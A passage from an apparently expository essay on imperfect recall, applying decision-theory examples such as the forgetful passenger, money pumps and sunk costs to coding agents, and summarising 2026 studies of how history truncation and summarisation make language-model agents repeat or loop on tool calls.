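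A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose that exactly one of two libraries reads a customer's files correctly, and each is equally likely to be that one. A coding agent chose its library based on either a trial on sample files, which is right with probability 0.8, or a forum post, which is right with probability 0.6. It relies on each equally often. It then reads a documentation page that favours the other library and is right with probability 0.65. Since the old and new evidence point to different libraries, the agent should follow whichever is more reliable.

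With full recall, the agent keeps a choice it based on a trial and reverses one it based on a forum post. If it has forgotten its reasons, it knows only that its choices of this kind are right with probability 0.7 on average. That is better than 0.65, so it never reverses either choice.

Now suppose that, with probability 0.2, the customer has since changed the file format, which makes the other library the right one. A choice based on a trial is now right with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68, and one based on a forum post with probability 0.56. The average is 0.62, which is below the page's accuracy of 0.65, so the forgetful agent reverses whenever the page disagrees with its choice. The agent with full recall still keeps the choices it based on a trial, because 0.68 is above 0.65.

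| Chance that the format changed | Old choice still right (trial, post, average) | Full recall: reverses | Forgetful: reverses | Full recall: ends up right | Forgetful: ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 | 23.5% | 0% | 72.5% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.68, 0.56, 0.62 | 24.1% | 46.4% | 66.5% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.58 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 65% | 65% |

The percentages are shares of all runs, including those in which the page agrees with the old choice. In every row, both agents want a library that reads the files. The forgetful agent can't treat its strong choices differently from its weak ones, so it keeps them all until the chance of a change passes 0.125, and then reverses them all. Above 0.25, even a careful trial is too out of date to outweigh the page, so forgetting the reasons makes no difference.

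*Action Volatility in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022) explains Hirshleifer and Welch's result similarly. As the world becomes more volatile, past actions reveal less about the present, so the forgetful player abandons them sooner than one who remembers the signals.

The forgetful agent can also reverse its earlier choice when the format never changes. If the page were right with probability 0.75, the agent would always reverse when the page disagreed, and would throw away its good trials. Its decision depends on how reliable the old choice looks compared with the new evidence. Welch and Hirshleifer likewise find that memory loss generally makes a firm cling to a policy only if the firm had followed it for long enough beforehand. If the firm had adopted it only recently, memory loss may make the firm too quick to abandon the policy.

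A long-standing policy has usually survived several chances to change it, but its survival is weak evidence that the policy is right if whoever kept it had stopped paying attention to new signals. Huang studies a chain of people who each see their predecessors' actions, but not their reasons, and receive one signal of their own. When the record of actions outweighs any single signal, the next person follows the record, and his action adds no information for those after him. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose the world never changes, every signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and undecided people copy the last person. Everyone then copies the first person and is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas someone who saw the first three signals and followed the majority would be right 89.6 per cent of the time.

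In a changing world the record goes out of date and the cascade ends. If the state of the world changes in 1 per cent of periods and signals are right 80 per cent of the time, Huang's formula limits a cascade to 19 periods. Rational people who see only past actions then change their own action at least once every 44 periods on average, more than twice as often as the world changes.

Huang also considers people who can see all past signals. When signals are right only 60 per cent of the time and the world changes in 1 per cent of periods, these people change their action about 50 per cent more often than people who see only past actions. This matches the inertia that Hirshleifer and Welch describe. When signals are very accurate and the world changes almost as often as signals are wrong, people who see the signals change their action less often than those who see only actions. The parallel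 with a single agent is not exact, because each person in the chain acts once and cares only about his own success, whereas a single agent might choose an action partly to leave its later self a more useful record.

### Sunk costs as evidence

An unfinished piece of work often comes with a record of how much it cost. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) argue that a forgetful investor should take these sunk costs into account. For an investor who remembers everything, they agree with the usual advice to ignore sunk costs, because nothing the investor does now can recover them.

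In their model, an investor learns a project's value *X* and the cost *c*₁ of starting it. If he starts, he later learns the cost *c*₂ of finishing, and he receives *X* only if he finishes. With full memory, he should finish whenever *c*₂ is no more than *X*, whatever he has already spent. If he remembers *c*₁ but not *X*, he should finish whenever *c*₂ is no more than the average value of the projects he would have started at that cost. This average rises with *c*₁ because he would have started expensive projects only if they were valuable enough. He is therefore more willing to finish a project that was expensive to start.

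Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect, after the airliner that France and Britain kept funding when they knew it would lose money. The effect appears even if the investor doesn't foresee that he will forget and starts out believing that he will finish everything, as long as he later works out what his earlier decision implies.

Sunk costs can also be a reason not to finish. If drilling the first wells was expensive, extracting the oil may be expensive too, so a high starting cost suggests a lower profit and makes the investor more inclined to stop. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect and show that either it or the opposite effect can be larger. In one of their numerical examples, a higher starting cost makes the investor less likely to finish a cheap project and more likely to finish an expensive one.

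Unlike the driver in the paradox, this investor has no reason to change his plan halfway. Baliga and Ely prove that the best plan he can make in advance is still best when he decides again at either stage, because any change that raised his expected payoff from that stage on would also have raised it at the start.

An experiment tested the theory on 100 business students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to finish, with equal probabilities. To make students forget the values, the experimenters showed two numbers for each project, with its value highlighted, and had students make the starting decisions for all 20 projects before any finishing decisions. At the second stage, students saw both numbers and the starting cost, without the highlighting. When the two numbers were the same, students still knew the value.

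A student who had paid 6 to start could work out that the project must be worth 12, since a project worth 7 could not make a profit at that price. He should therefore pay 10 to finish it. If he had paid only 1, the project was worth 9.5 on average and he should abandon it. These are the shares of projects that students finished when finishing cost 10:

| | Had paid 1 to start | Had paid 6 to start |
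|---|---|---|
| Knew the value was 12 | 90% | 58% |
| Had to remember whether it was 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

The top row contradicts the theory, which predicts no difference when students know the value. The students seem to have added the starting cost to the finishing cost. The nine-point difference in the bottom row is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance. Baliga and Ely's main result is the 41-point swing between the rows, which is very unlikely to be chance, but much of it comes from the unexplained bias in the top row. Baliga and Ely also separately analysed the students who had always finished when they knew the value was 12. In the forgetful condition, these students finished 50 per cent of the projects that had cost 6 to start and 32 per cent of those that had cost 1, a difference that is again of borderline significance. So the students probably used sunk costs as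 a clue, but much less than they should have. A perfect reasoner with no memory of the values would have finished all the projects that cost 6 to start and none of those that cost 1.

A coding agent that finds a half-finished migration to a new database faces a similar choice between finishing the work and rolling it back. Evidence that the agent planned a large effort is a reason to finish, provided it knew roughly how much work the migration would take and was free to decline it. If the work was supposed to take an hour and has taken a day, the extra time is not evidence that the migration is valuable, and it may be a sign that the rest will be hard too.

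Organisations can also undo useful work after losing the reasons for it. Baliga and Ely quote a case from Anand, Manz and Glick (1998), in which managers at an aerospace company chose an engineer to become the in-house expert on a new technology. The managers who supported the technology then moved elsewhere, and the engineer went back to normal duties. After more management changes, the company realised that it needed the technology, but no one remembered that it already had an expert, so it repeated the whole process.

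### Changes the agent does not recognise

An agent whose context no longer contains its past actions or the reasons for them may find a change in a file and not know who made it. For example, it might find a two-second pause in a function that should be fast. The agent may have added the pause itself to work around a fault in a remote service, or someone else may have left it there after debugging.

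Suppose the agent's own edits are right 80 per cent of the time, unexplained edits by others are right 40 per cent of the time, and this edit is equally likely to be either. The agent reads the code and concludes that the pause is a mistake. Such conclusions are right 70 per cent of the time, whoever made the edit.

| Who made the edit | Chance it is right, before reading | Chance it is right, after reading | Better bet |
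|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 80% | 63% | keep |
| Someone else | 40% | 22% | revert |
| The agent can't tell | 60% | 39% | revert |

An agent should remove its own edit if it doesn't recognise it, even though it would leave the edit alone if it did. The last column assumes that wrongly removing a good edit does as much harm as leaving a bad one. If wrongly removing a good edit does three times as much harm, the agent should revert only when the edit has less than a 25 per cent chance of being right, so it should keep the pause, which has a 39 per cent chance. Looking up the author in the version-control history would raise the agent's chance of making the right decision from 61 to 72 per cent, so it should usually do that first.

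The chance that an edit is the agent's own depends on the agent's habits. Suppose one project in five arrives with a stray pause, and the agent adds a pause to all the others in its first session. Every project then has a pause when the second session begins, and 80 per cent of these pauses are the agent's own. With the other figures unchanged, once the agent has read the code, there is a 52 per cent chance that the pause is right, and the agent should keep it. If the agent instead adds a pause to only a tenth of the projects that lack one, just 29 per cent of the pauses it finds are its own, and it should revert. An agent that often makes a certain kind of edit should therefore hesitate to remove unexplained edits of that kind. Otherwise it may remove the pause, see the remote service fail, add the pause again, forget doing so, and remove it again.

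The table probably makes reverting look too attractive when the edit is the agent's own. Two calls to the same model tend to judge the same code similarly. So if the agent added the pause earlier but would not add it now, it may well have had information then that is no longer in its context, though it may also have made an unlucky random choice. Its disapproval of its own edit is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than the 70 per cent figure implies.

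People face a similar problem when they try to remember their own choices. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues analysed memory errors in three experiments with 500 participants in total and found that people reconstruct a past decision partly from what they would decide now. An agent that identified its own edits this way would tend to conclude that it had not made the ones whose reasons it had forgotten, which are the riskiest edits to judge by appearance.

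### Flipping and setting

Repeating some actions undoes them. Suppose a program's debug mode is initially off, and an agent needs it on at the end of the task. The agent reaches the same step twice, can't tell the visits apart, and can't see whether the mode is on. Its only command toggles the mode.

If it always flips, it turns the mode on and then off again. If it never flips, the mode stays off. If it flips with probability *q* at each visit, using fresh randomness, the mode ends up on only when it flips exactly once, which has probability

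2*q*(1 − *q*).

The agent's probability of success is highest at *q* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, and no available rule gives a higher one. Under this rule, the agent turns the mode on and then off again in a quarter of its runs, even though it wants the mode on throughout.

An agent with a command that sets the mode to "on" can use it at every visit and always succeed, without knowing how many visits there have been or how the mode started. An agent that can only flip the mode needs this information. If the mode starts at "off" and there are three visits, flipping every time works, because the mode goes on, off and on again. If there are either one or two visits, with equal probability, the best the agent can do is flip with probability 3/4 at each visit, which succeeds 56 per cent of the time.

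Some ordinary commands are flips, though not obviously. In the version-control system Git, reverting the latest commit adds a new commit that undoes it. If an agent forgets this and reverts the latest commit again, it brings the original change back. Restoring a file from a named earlier version has the same result however often the agent does it. Swapping two arguments in a function call is also a flip, but writing them out in the intended order is not.

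### When the present state is enough

The agent with the flip command needs no memory if it can see the mode. It can follow the rule "flip if the mode is off", which always succeeds. If it sees that the mode is on and still needs it on, turning it off is a mistake, even if the agent has forgotten its earlier flips.

Forgetting matters only when an agent's history contains useful information that it cannot observe in the present. If the agent can see everything that affects the results of its next actions, the best action depends only on the current state, so full recall gives no advantage. If it can also predict exactly what each action will do, and every step has a cost, its best plan never returns to an earlier state, because skipping the detour would bring it to the same state at a lower total cost.

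There is an exception when outcomes are uncertain. An agent may upgrade a package, find that the upgrade has broken the build, and roll it back. The agent can see everything relevant at each step, and the reversal is sensible because the upgrade didn't do what the agent had reason to expect.

Whether an agent can judge its earlier work from the present state alone often depends on small details. If a comment beside the two-second pause explains that the remote service rejects faster calls, the agent recovers the reason for the pause and should keep it while that remains true. A test that fails without the pause would be almost as useful, and an agent that can run one quickly should do so before deciding. If the test passes without the pause but never contacts the remote service, the result is weaker evidence that the pause is unnecessary.

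Even when an agent's reasons for a choice are gone, knowing that it made the choice may be enough reason to keep it. In the library example with no change of format, the old choice is right with probability 0.7 and the new page is right with probability 0.65. An agent that switches libraries because of that page is making a mistake, even if it has forgotten its reasons, since the best forgetful agent would have kept the library it had.

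## What language-model agents do when their history is cut

An agent that has lost the record of an action often has good reason to repeat it. Language-model agents with shortened histories do repeat themselves, but so do agents with their full history. To measure how much of the repetition comes from forgetting, an experimenter has to change only what the agent can remember, as several teams did in 2026.

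### Deleting a single step

In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test (they are a different team from the one behind *Slipstream*). They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, coding problems from CodeGym, which an agent solves by calling tools. Whenever the history passed 4,096 tokens, the program kept the instructions and the six most recent messages and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the model.

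The team took 300 histories from these runs, each ending just before the model's next choice, and made two versions of each, one with the last completed call and its result and one without them. The model then chose its next action eight times from each version. It repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. Reweighting the sample to match the usual mix of looping and other runs barely changed the gap.

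An agent with imperfect recall should behave roughly this way, like the coding agent that raised its timeout twice.

A second test shows which part of the record matters. Chen and colleagues took 150 points where the model had looped in a real run and gave it five versions of the context, matched for length.

| What the context contains | Model repeats the call |
|---|---|
| The original call and its result | 15.3% |
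| A one-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same statement inside the summary | 16.5% |
| The result, without saying that the agent made the call | 18.9% |
| Neither the call nor the result | 43.3% |

The wording and position of the record made little difference. Even the bare result, with no sign that the agent had asked for it, prevented most of the extra repeats. This makes sense for lookups, because no matter who asked first, an agent that has the answer doesn't need to ask again.

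The first test removed the agent's latest step, which compaction always keeps. It shows that a missing record causes repeats, but not how many repeats compaction causes over a whole run.

### Shorter histories in AppWorld

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whole runs on tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as a payment service and a music player. The agent operates the apps by writing short programs, for example to deny certain payment requests or move some files. AppWorld is a mild test of forgetting because the apps keep their own data, so an agent that has lost an earlier result can usually retrieve it again.

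One model, MiniMax-M3, acted as the agent and wrote the summaries for compaction. It attempted 147 tasks with its full history, with truncation and with compaction, under several context-length limits. At limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens, truncation did as well as compaction or slightly better, although it throws away far more. Compaction did better only at the tightest limit, where the agent solved 72.8 per cent of tasks with compaction and 42.2 per cent with truncation. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

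Min and colleagues suggest that truncation works because it keeps the latest steps word for word. A summary replaces those steps with a description of what has happened and what comes next, and an agent reading it may lose track of where it is in the task.

They also ran a larger comparison on 168 other tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The agent and a second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, each attempted every task twice. The summaries in this table use the standard prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

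| History | MiniMax-M3: average success | Solved in both runs | Solved in at least one run | Kimi-K2.7-Code: average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Truncation | 63.7% | 53.0% | 74.4% | 58.3% |
| Summary | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% | 46.1% |

Here MiniMax-M3 did better overall with summaries than with truncation, but only because of the hardest tasks, where it solved 60.3 per cent with summaries and 33.3 per cent with truncation. Truncation was still better on the easy and medium tasks, and it was better overall for Kimi-K2.7-Code. So neither method is better in general, and a result for one model and one limit may not carry over to another.

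The two middle columns show that cutting the history makes the agent less consistent on tasks it is able to solve, an effect not visible in the averages. With its full history, MiniMax-M3 solved about 17 per cent of tasks in one run but not in the other. This share was 21 per cent with truncation and 24 per cent with summaries. In the first set of tasks, the inconsistency grew as the limit tightened, and the tasks that normally took the most steps were affected most.

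On medium and hard tasks, agents with truncated histories also needed substantially more steps than agents with full histories. This suggests that they spent some of those steps fetching lost information again.

### The steps just after a compaction

Min and colleagues tested their explanation at fixed points in recorded runs, starting with the last decision of each run that had included a compaction. At that point, the agent should declare the task finished. They gave the model its actual summary, a truncated history of the same length, or the full history, and sampled ten next actions from each. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the model ended the task in 44.6 per cent of samples with the summary, 77.2 per cent with the truncated history and 66.6 per cent with the full history.

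An agent that doesn't recognise that it has finished will keep acting, and will probably repeat some of its earlier actions. The loss of old steps can't explain the failure here, because the truncated history had also lost them, and the model stopped more readily with it than with the full history. But the test covers only the ends of runs, so it wouldn't detect whether truncation also makes an agent stop too early.

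Next, they measured how much influence recent steps keep after a compaction. They sampled 24 next actions from each of several contexts and compared them with the model's actions given the full history. Their measure of difference is 0 if the model chooses each action equally often in both cases and 1 if the choices never overlap.

| Treatment of the steps since the previous summary | Difference from full-history choices |
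|---|---|
| Kept word for word | 0.149 |
| Summarised | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent steps added 0.140 to the difference, compared with keeping them word for word. Summarising them added 0.084, or 60 per cent as much, so by this measure summarising was closer to deleting the steps than to keeping them. A different choice is not necessarily worse, so Min and colleagues then let the agent act.

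In this last test, a paired replay, they restored the state of the apps at each of 590 compaction points and ran the agent both with the recent steps written out and with the new summary in their place. They ran each version five times at an agent's first compaction and three times at later ones, for 4,640 runs in all. Each run lasted up to five actions, and the apps responded to every action as usual.

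At the first action after a compaction, the summary added 0.108 blocked actions (actions that made AppWorld return an error) per run, but only 0.031 repeats of an earlier call. The effect on repeats grew at the second action, and both effects stayed positive through the fifth.

This order suggests that some of the repetition serves to recover lost information. The agent tries to continue, finds that it lacks something it needs, and fetches it again. If the missing item is a contact's details or an access token, asking for it again is the right response, and an agent that refused to repeat any call would be stuck.

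Some of the errors came from false information. Min and colleagues mention summaries that gave a variable the wrong name, which made the agent's next piece of code fail. They recognise that the agent may go wrong because the summary omits something, because it misstates how much work is done, or because the agent uses the summary poorly. Their experiments do not fully separate these causes.

From the second compaction on, both versions began with an older summary instead of the full history, so the test measures what one further compaction adds. The total effect of all compactions in a run could be larger. The count also misses calls that make the same request in slightly different words, because a repeat had to match an earlier call exactly.

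### Fetching again and checking again

Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, studied why agents repeat themselves. They gave seven models 1,514 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent answers a question using files, databases, documents and the web. Their compaction is more drastic than AppWorld's. After every step, the model rewrites a working memory of limited size that lists the goal, the finished work, the values computed so far and the evidence for them, and the open questions. The next step starts from that memory instead of the history.

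The models fell into three groups based on how they behaved without compaction. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra usually inspected the data before answering. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 often answered without looking at any data. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash looked at the data but often gave up, and even without compaction they repeated an identical action in 28 to 29 per cent of runs.

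Compaction made repeated actions more common in all three groups. The share of runs with at least one identical repeat rose by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Even the strongest models were affected, although the three that inspected the data first rarely fell into long loops. Long repetitive runs roughly doubled for Gemini and GLM, from 11 to 23 per cent.

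Each group's average accuracy changed by no more than two points, so the main harm was higher cost. Compaction kept each prompt short, but the extra calls and constant rewriting raised the price per task by 22 to 77 per cent, depending on the group.

The loops had two causes. Gemini and GLM mostly repeated calls to recover something that a rewrite had dropped. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mostly repeated calls to check a result that was still in memory. Such checks made up 81 per cent of their repeats, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini and GLM.

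In one task, GPT-5.5 had to find which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. Without compaction, it answered in five to seven calls. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by its ninth call but then took about 300 more actions to verify it. On DataClaw, one of the benchmarks, 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's runs reached at least 100 calls with compaction, compared with none without it.

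Even with the answer in memory all along, an agent can forget that it has checked it. Suppose that each rewrite of its memory keeps the value but drops the record of the latest check. The agent then repeatedly finds a value that it has apparently never verified. It is absentminded in the theory's sense, because it can't tell the first occasion from the fiftieth, so if one check is worthwhile in that situation, it will check every time.

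Sourati and colleagues instead attribute the behaviour to the model distrusting its result. Both explanations can be true. A working memory replaces the table the agent used to compute a number with a note of the number, and the note gives less reason for confidence than the table. That could explain why the agent checks the number, but for it to check 300 times, it must also have lost or disregarded the record of its earlier checks.

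Looping also depended on the task. GPT-5.5 looped in 22 per cent of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70 per cent on tasks of eleven or more. The length of a model's run without compaction and the amount of computation the task needed were both good predictors of whether the model would loop with compaction. The model's usual habits did not predict looping. Tasks that require an agent to hold many intermediate values seem to start the loops, as one would expect if limited memory were responsible.

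### Repeating with the record in view

Forgetting can't fully explain looping, because agents also loop when their history is intact. Chen and colleagues count a run as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. Rerunning a test after an edit doesn't count if the result changes. By this definition, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of its CodeGym runs with its full history in the context.

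In one of their examples, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool that found an unvisited server and another that marked a server as visited. It searched, got the server at row 3 and column 0, and didn't mark it. Later it ran the same search twice in a row and got the same server both times, because it still hadn't marked it. When it made the last of these calls, the previous search and its result were directly above in the context, but the agent didn't infer that only marking the server would change the result.

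Cutting the history made loops much more common.

| Qwen3-8B's history in CodeGym | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Full | 29.0% |
| Standard summary | 57.3% |
| Summary with a trace of executed calls | 52.0% |
| Summary with warnings about past actions | 54.0% |
| Summary with a ledger of tried actions | 62.7% |
| Truncation | 65.3% |

The three middle summaries were meant to stop repetition by keeping a list of what the agent had done, but they hardly helped. Each figure for them comes from a single run through 300 tasks, so a five-point difference from the standard summary could be chance and isn't enough to conclude that the ledger makes matters worse. But if the loops came mainly from the agent not knowing what it had done, these lists should have helped a lot, and none did.

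Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern. It looped in 34.0 per cent of runs with its full history, 47.1 per cent with ordinary summaries and 64.4 per cent with a structured trace of its actions. The comparison with the full history is less reliable, because the figures for summaries include only runs long enough to trigger a summary, and longer runs have more opportunities to loop even without compaction. Almost all of Qwen3-8B's runs were long enough, so its figures don't have this problem.

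A list of past calls may even encourage repetition in some models. If the list contains many similar calls, the repetition could reinforce itself, as Pipis and colleagues observed with repeated text.

Chen and colleagues also tried a program that blocks any repeated call and returns the earlier result. The program hardly changed what the agent attempted. Qwen3-8B proposed a call it had already made in 71.3 per cent of tasks with the program and in 69.8 per cent without it.

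Averaged over six Qwen and Gemini models with compaction, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. A loop can use up the steps an agent needs to finish, but a hard task can also make an agent both loop and fail, so the difference doesn't show that loops cause failure.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found that agents can loop less when their information gets worse. They used the Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. The agent has 20 moves to release one particular part. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a written description of every part's position. With a set probability, the experimenters reversed the reported outcome of its last move, so a part that had moved seemed to have stayed put, or vice versa.

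With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 7 of 30 trials (23.3 per cent). When 40 per cent of the reports were false, it solved the puzzle in about 20 of 30. Zenkri and Brock defined a loop as a sequence of at least three moves that occurs at least twice in a trial. Loops were about 26 per cent less common at the 40 per cent noise level than with accurate reports. At higher levels of noise, loops became more common again and success fell.

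A false report changes what the agent sees, which probably pushes it out of a routine it would otherwise repeat, as random choice did for the memoryless agents of Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan. The experiment varied what the agent observed but not what it could remember, so it does not estimate the effect of forgetting. Fewer loops were also only correlated with more successes, and false reports may have helped in other ways.

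The Lockbox is the only experiment here in which repeating a move can undo it. Every part has two positions, so moving it twice puts it back. If all the moves in a loop succeed, repeating the loop restores the starting position, and the agent has used up its moves without making progress. The other studies count repeats, errors and constant choices, but not reversals.

### Memory from one game to the next

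In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) added memory to agents that had none. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters played five small games with hidden information, including two simple forms of poker and a bidding game with dice. The models received no information about earlier hands in the first condition, a one-line summary of them in the second, and both the summary and a transcript of recent hands in the third.

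The team measured how often a model made the same choice in every hand that offered it the same legal actions. Without memory, the prompts are often identical from hand to hand, so some constancy is inevitable at temperature 0. Memory reduced constancy in 9 of the 13 combinations of model and game in which it could fall. The largest drops came when the model was given the transcript. In one form of poker, for example, OLMo-2-13B's share of constant choices fell from 100 to 29 per cent.

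This is limited evidence that memory frees a model from repetition, because only 4 combinations still showed the reduction at a temperature of 0.2. The added length of the prompt may also have mattered more than the history in it, since any longer prompt can push a model out of a fixed response at temperature 0. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they didn't test a prompt of the same length with no history, which would settle the question.

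There was also no clear evidence that the models used their memory to adapt to their opponents. A constant choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since the near-optimal strategy that the team used for comparison in Dark Hex, a small board game in which players can't see each other's pieces, made constant choices too. Each hand is a new game, so a model that repeats a choice isn't redoing finished work. The experiment mainly shows how easily a change in context length could be mistaken for an effect of memory. This is a reason to trust Chen and colleagues' length-matched test more than a simple comparison of long and short histories.

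### How much of the repetition comes from forgetting

In CodeGym, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3 per cent of runs with standard summaries and in 29.0 per cent with its full history. By a rough estimate, then, about half of the runs that looped with summaries would not have looped with the full history. Another figure from the same study gives nearly the same estimate. In 25.2 per cent of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. In another 32.1 per cent, or 56 per cent of those that looped, it repeated only calls whose original record had gone.

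The share of looping due to compaction is higher if one counts repeated actions instead of runs. Compaction multiplied the number of looping actions per task by more than 3.5, so it accounts for at least 250 of every 350 looping actions in runs with summaries, or 71 per cent. Forgetting makes more runs loop, and it also seems to make loops longer or more frequent in the runs that have them.

These figures estimate the total effect of compaction. The effect of forgetting alone is somewhat smaller, because a summary may also mention a call that the model then ignores, or misreport the state of the work, as some of the AppWorld summaries did. In the workloads that *Slipstream* studied, omissions made up about 90 per cent of summary failures, which suggests that misreporting is the smaller problem. But those tasks and models were different, so the figure may not hold for CodeGym.

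For other models, whether forgetting explains the repetition depends on what counts as forgetting. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash mostly fetched again what they had lost, so forgetting explains most of the repetition that compaction added. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, losing a result can explain at most 19 per cent of repeats. But GPT-5.5's runs of 100 or more calls on DataClaw occurred only with compaction. If its full history would have prevented them, they must have been caused at least partly by something missing from the working memory, even if it wasn't the result.

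A repeat caused by forgetting can still be irrational. The best plan would have an agent ask again for a phone number it has lost, but checking the same answer 300 times is a poor rule whether or not the agent remembers the earlier checks, since checking less often would take fewer steps and rarely change the answer. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid its own loops, it looped in 6.1 per cent of runs with the same kind of summary, took a third as many steps and solved about as many tasks. Forgetting made the untrained model loop more, but it could have avoided most of those loops with the memory it had.

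## Telling forgetfulness from incoherent preferences

An agent that converts a project's files to a new format and later converts them back may have forgotten why it made the change, or it may have circular preferences, in which case it would never settle on a format even with a perfect memory. The logs can be identical in both cases. The traditional test for circular preferences is whether someone could drain the agent of its money, but a forgetful agent with coherent preferences can fail that test too.

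### Money pumps and forgetful buyers

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) explains how these preferences can ruin him. He starts with A and should be willing to trade it for C, and then C for B. A trader then offers him A back for a small payment, and he accepts because he prefers A to B. He now has what he started with and less money, and the trader can begin again. In one of the book's examples, a job candidate slips a dean $20 each time he swaps one contract for another, and soon he has his first offer back and $60 less.

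The candidate knows at every swap which contract he has, which one he will get and what the swap costs. A forgetful buyer may not know one of these things, and can then lose money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a software licence is worth $100 to an agent, a second copy is worth nothing, and the price is $20. A seller offers the licence on two occasions, and the agent can't tell whether it has already bought one. If it always accepts, it pays $40 for a benefit it could have had for $20, and so gains $60. Its best rule is to accept with probability 0.8 each time, which gains $64 on average but still leads it to buy two licences in 64 per cent of runs. If the agent instead takes each offer to be the only one, it accepts every time, and after ten offers it has paid $200 for a licence worth $100.

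The seller can do this because he remembers the earlier sales and the buyer doesn't. Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, describes the exploiter in such arguments as a bookie who knows no more than the agent. Without that condition, the arguments would imply that anyone who ever lost money to a better-informed trader was irrational. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (2024) also accepts that forgetful agents are vulnerable to guaranteed losses without being irrational, but denies that the same excuse works for people whose standards for knowledge shift with the stakes.

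Memory can also hide a real cycle in an agent's preferences. MacIver (2016), in *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that someone whose preferences are circular at any given moment may never show it in a series of trades, because he can make it a rule to stop trading once he notices he is being exploited. He can also look ahead and refuse the first trade. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a more persistent exploiter who can trap even a trader who reasons backwards from the last offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find the assumptions behind such backward reasoning implausible. MacIver's trader is the bigger worry for someone inspecting an agent's log, since software that can read its own history can easily follow the same rule. Whether an agent loses money therefore doesn't show whether its preferences are circular.

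### The forgetful passenger

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry give an example in which a passenger seems to change his mind for no reason. He is riding in a car he doesn't control, which turns off the road with probability 1/2 at the first intersection and, if it gets that far, with probability 1/2 at the second. He can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. At the start and at each intersection, someone offers him a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both.

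At the start, the car has a 1/4 chance of passing both, so the ticket is worth $25 and he refuses it, since buying would lose him $5 on average. When he comes to an intersection, he believes with probability 2/3 that it is the first and 1/3 that it is the second. The chance that the ticket pays is now

2/3 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/3,

so the ticket is worth $33⅓ and he buys it, for an expected gain of $3⅓. Yet he was certain at the start that he would reach an intersection, and reaching it told him nothing.

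His two choices are consistent because buying at an intersection means buying at every intersection the car goes through.

| What the car does | Probability | Tickets bought | Passenger's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off at the first intersection | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Turns off at the second | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| Passes both | 1/4 | 2 | +$140 |

This policy gains $5 on average, or $3⅓ for each of the 1.5 tickets he buys on an average trip. A ticket is a bad buy at the start and at the first intersection, but a good one at the second. He would like to buy only at the second, but he can't recognise it, and buying at both is better than buying at neither. These preferences all follow from wanting more money.

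An exploiter who knows where the car is can still guarantee that he loses money. At the start, she offers him $26 for a promise to pay her $100 if the car passes both intersections. He accepts, because he puts the promise's expected cost at $25. At the first intersection, she offers to cancel the promise for $33. He accepts, because he now puts its expected cost at $33⅓. He loses $7 wherever the car goes.

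She has to make the second offer at the first intersection and nowhere else. If she sold him a $33 ticket at every intersection, he would gain $1.50 on average, which agrees with Milano and Perea's theorem about bets offered at every exit. If he knew that she made the offer only at the first intersection, he could infer from it where he was, and he would decline. Her profit, like the licence seller's, comes from knowing something he doesn't.

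The effect doesn't require absentmindedness. *The Forgetful Passenger* includes a second trip, with ordinary forgetting, in which a chance at a $100 prize is worth $33⅓ at the start and is sure to be worth $50 later. Three equally likely routes would give these values. The passenger sees a red sign on the first route and a blue sign on the second. On the third, which leads to the prize, he sees a red sign and then a blue one, but he has forgotten the red sign by the time he sees the blue. Whichever sign he sees, he can rule out only one of the two routes without a prize, so his probability for the prize rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

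### Does rationality bind an agent across time?

The passenger loses his $7 through two choices that were each sensible when he made them. Whether this is irrational depends on whether a rational agent's attitudes have to fit together over time. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that they don't. He holds that what people ought to believe at any moment depends directly only on their mental state then. Their beliefs about what they thought at other times should play the same role as their beliefs about what other people think.

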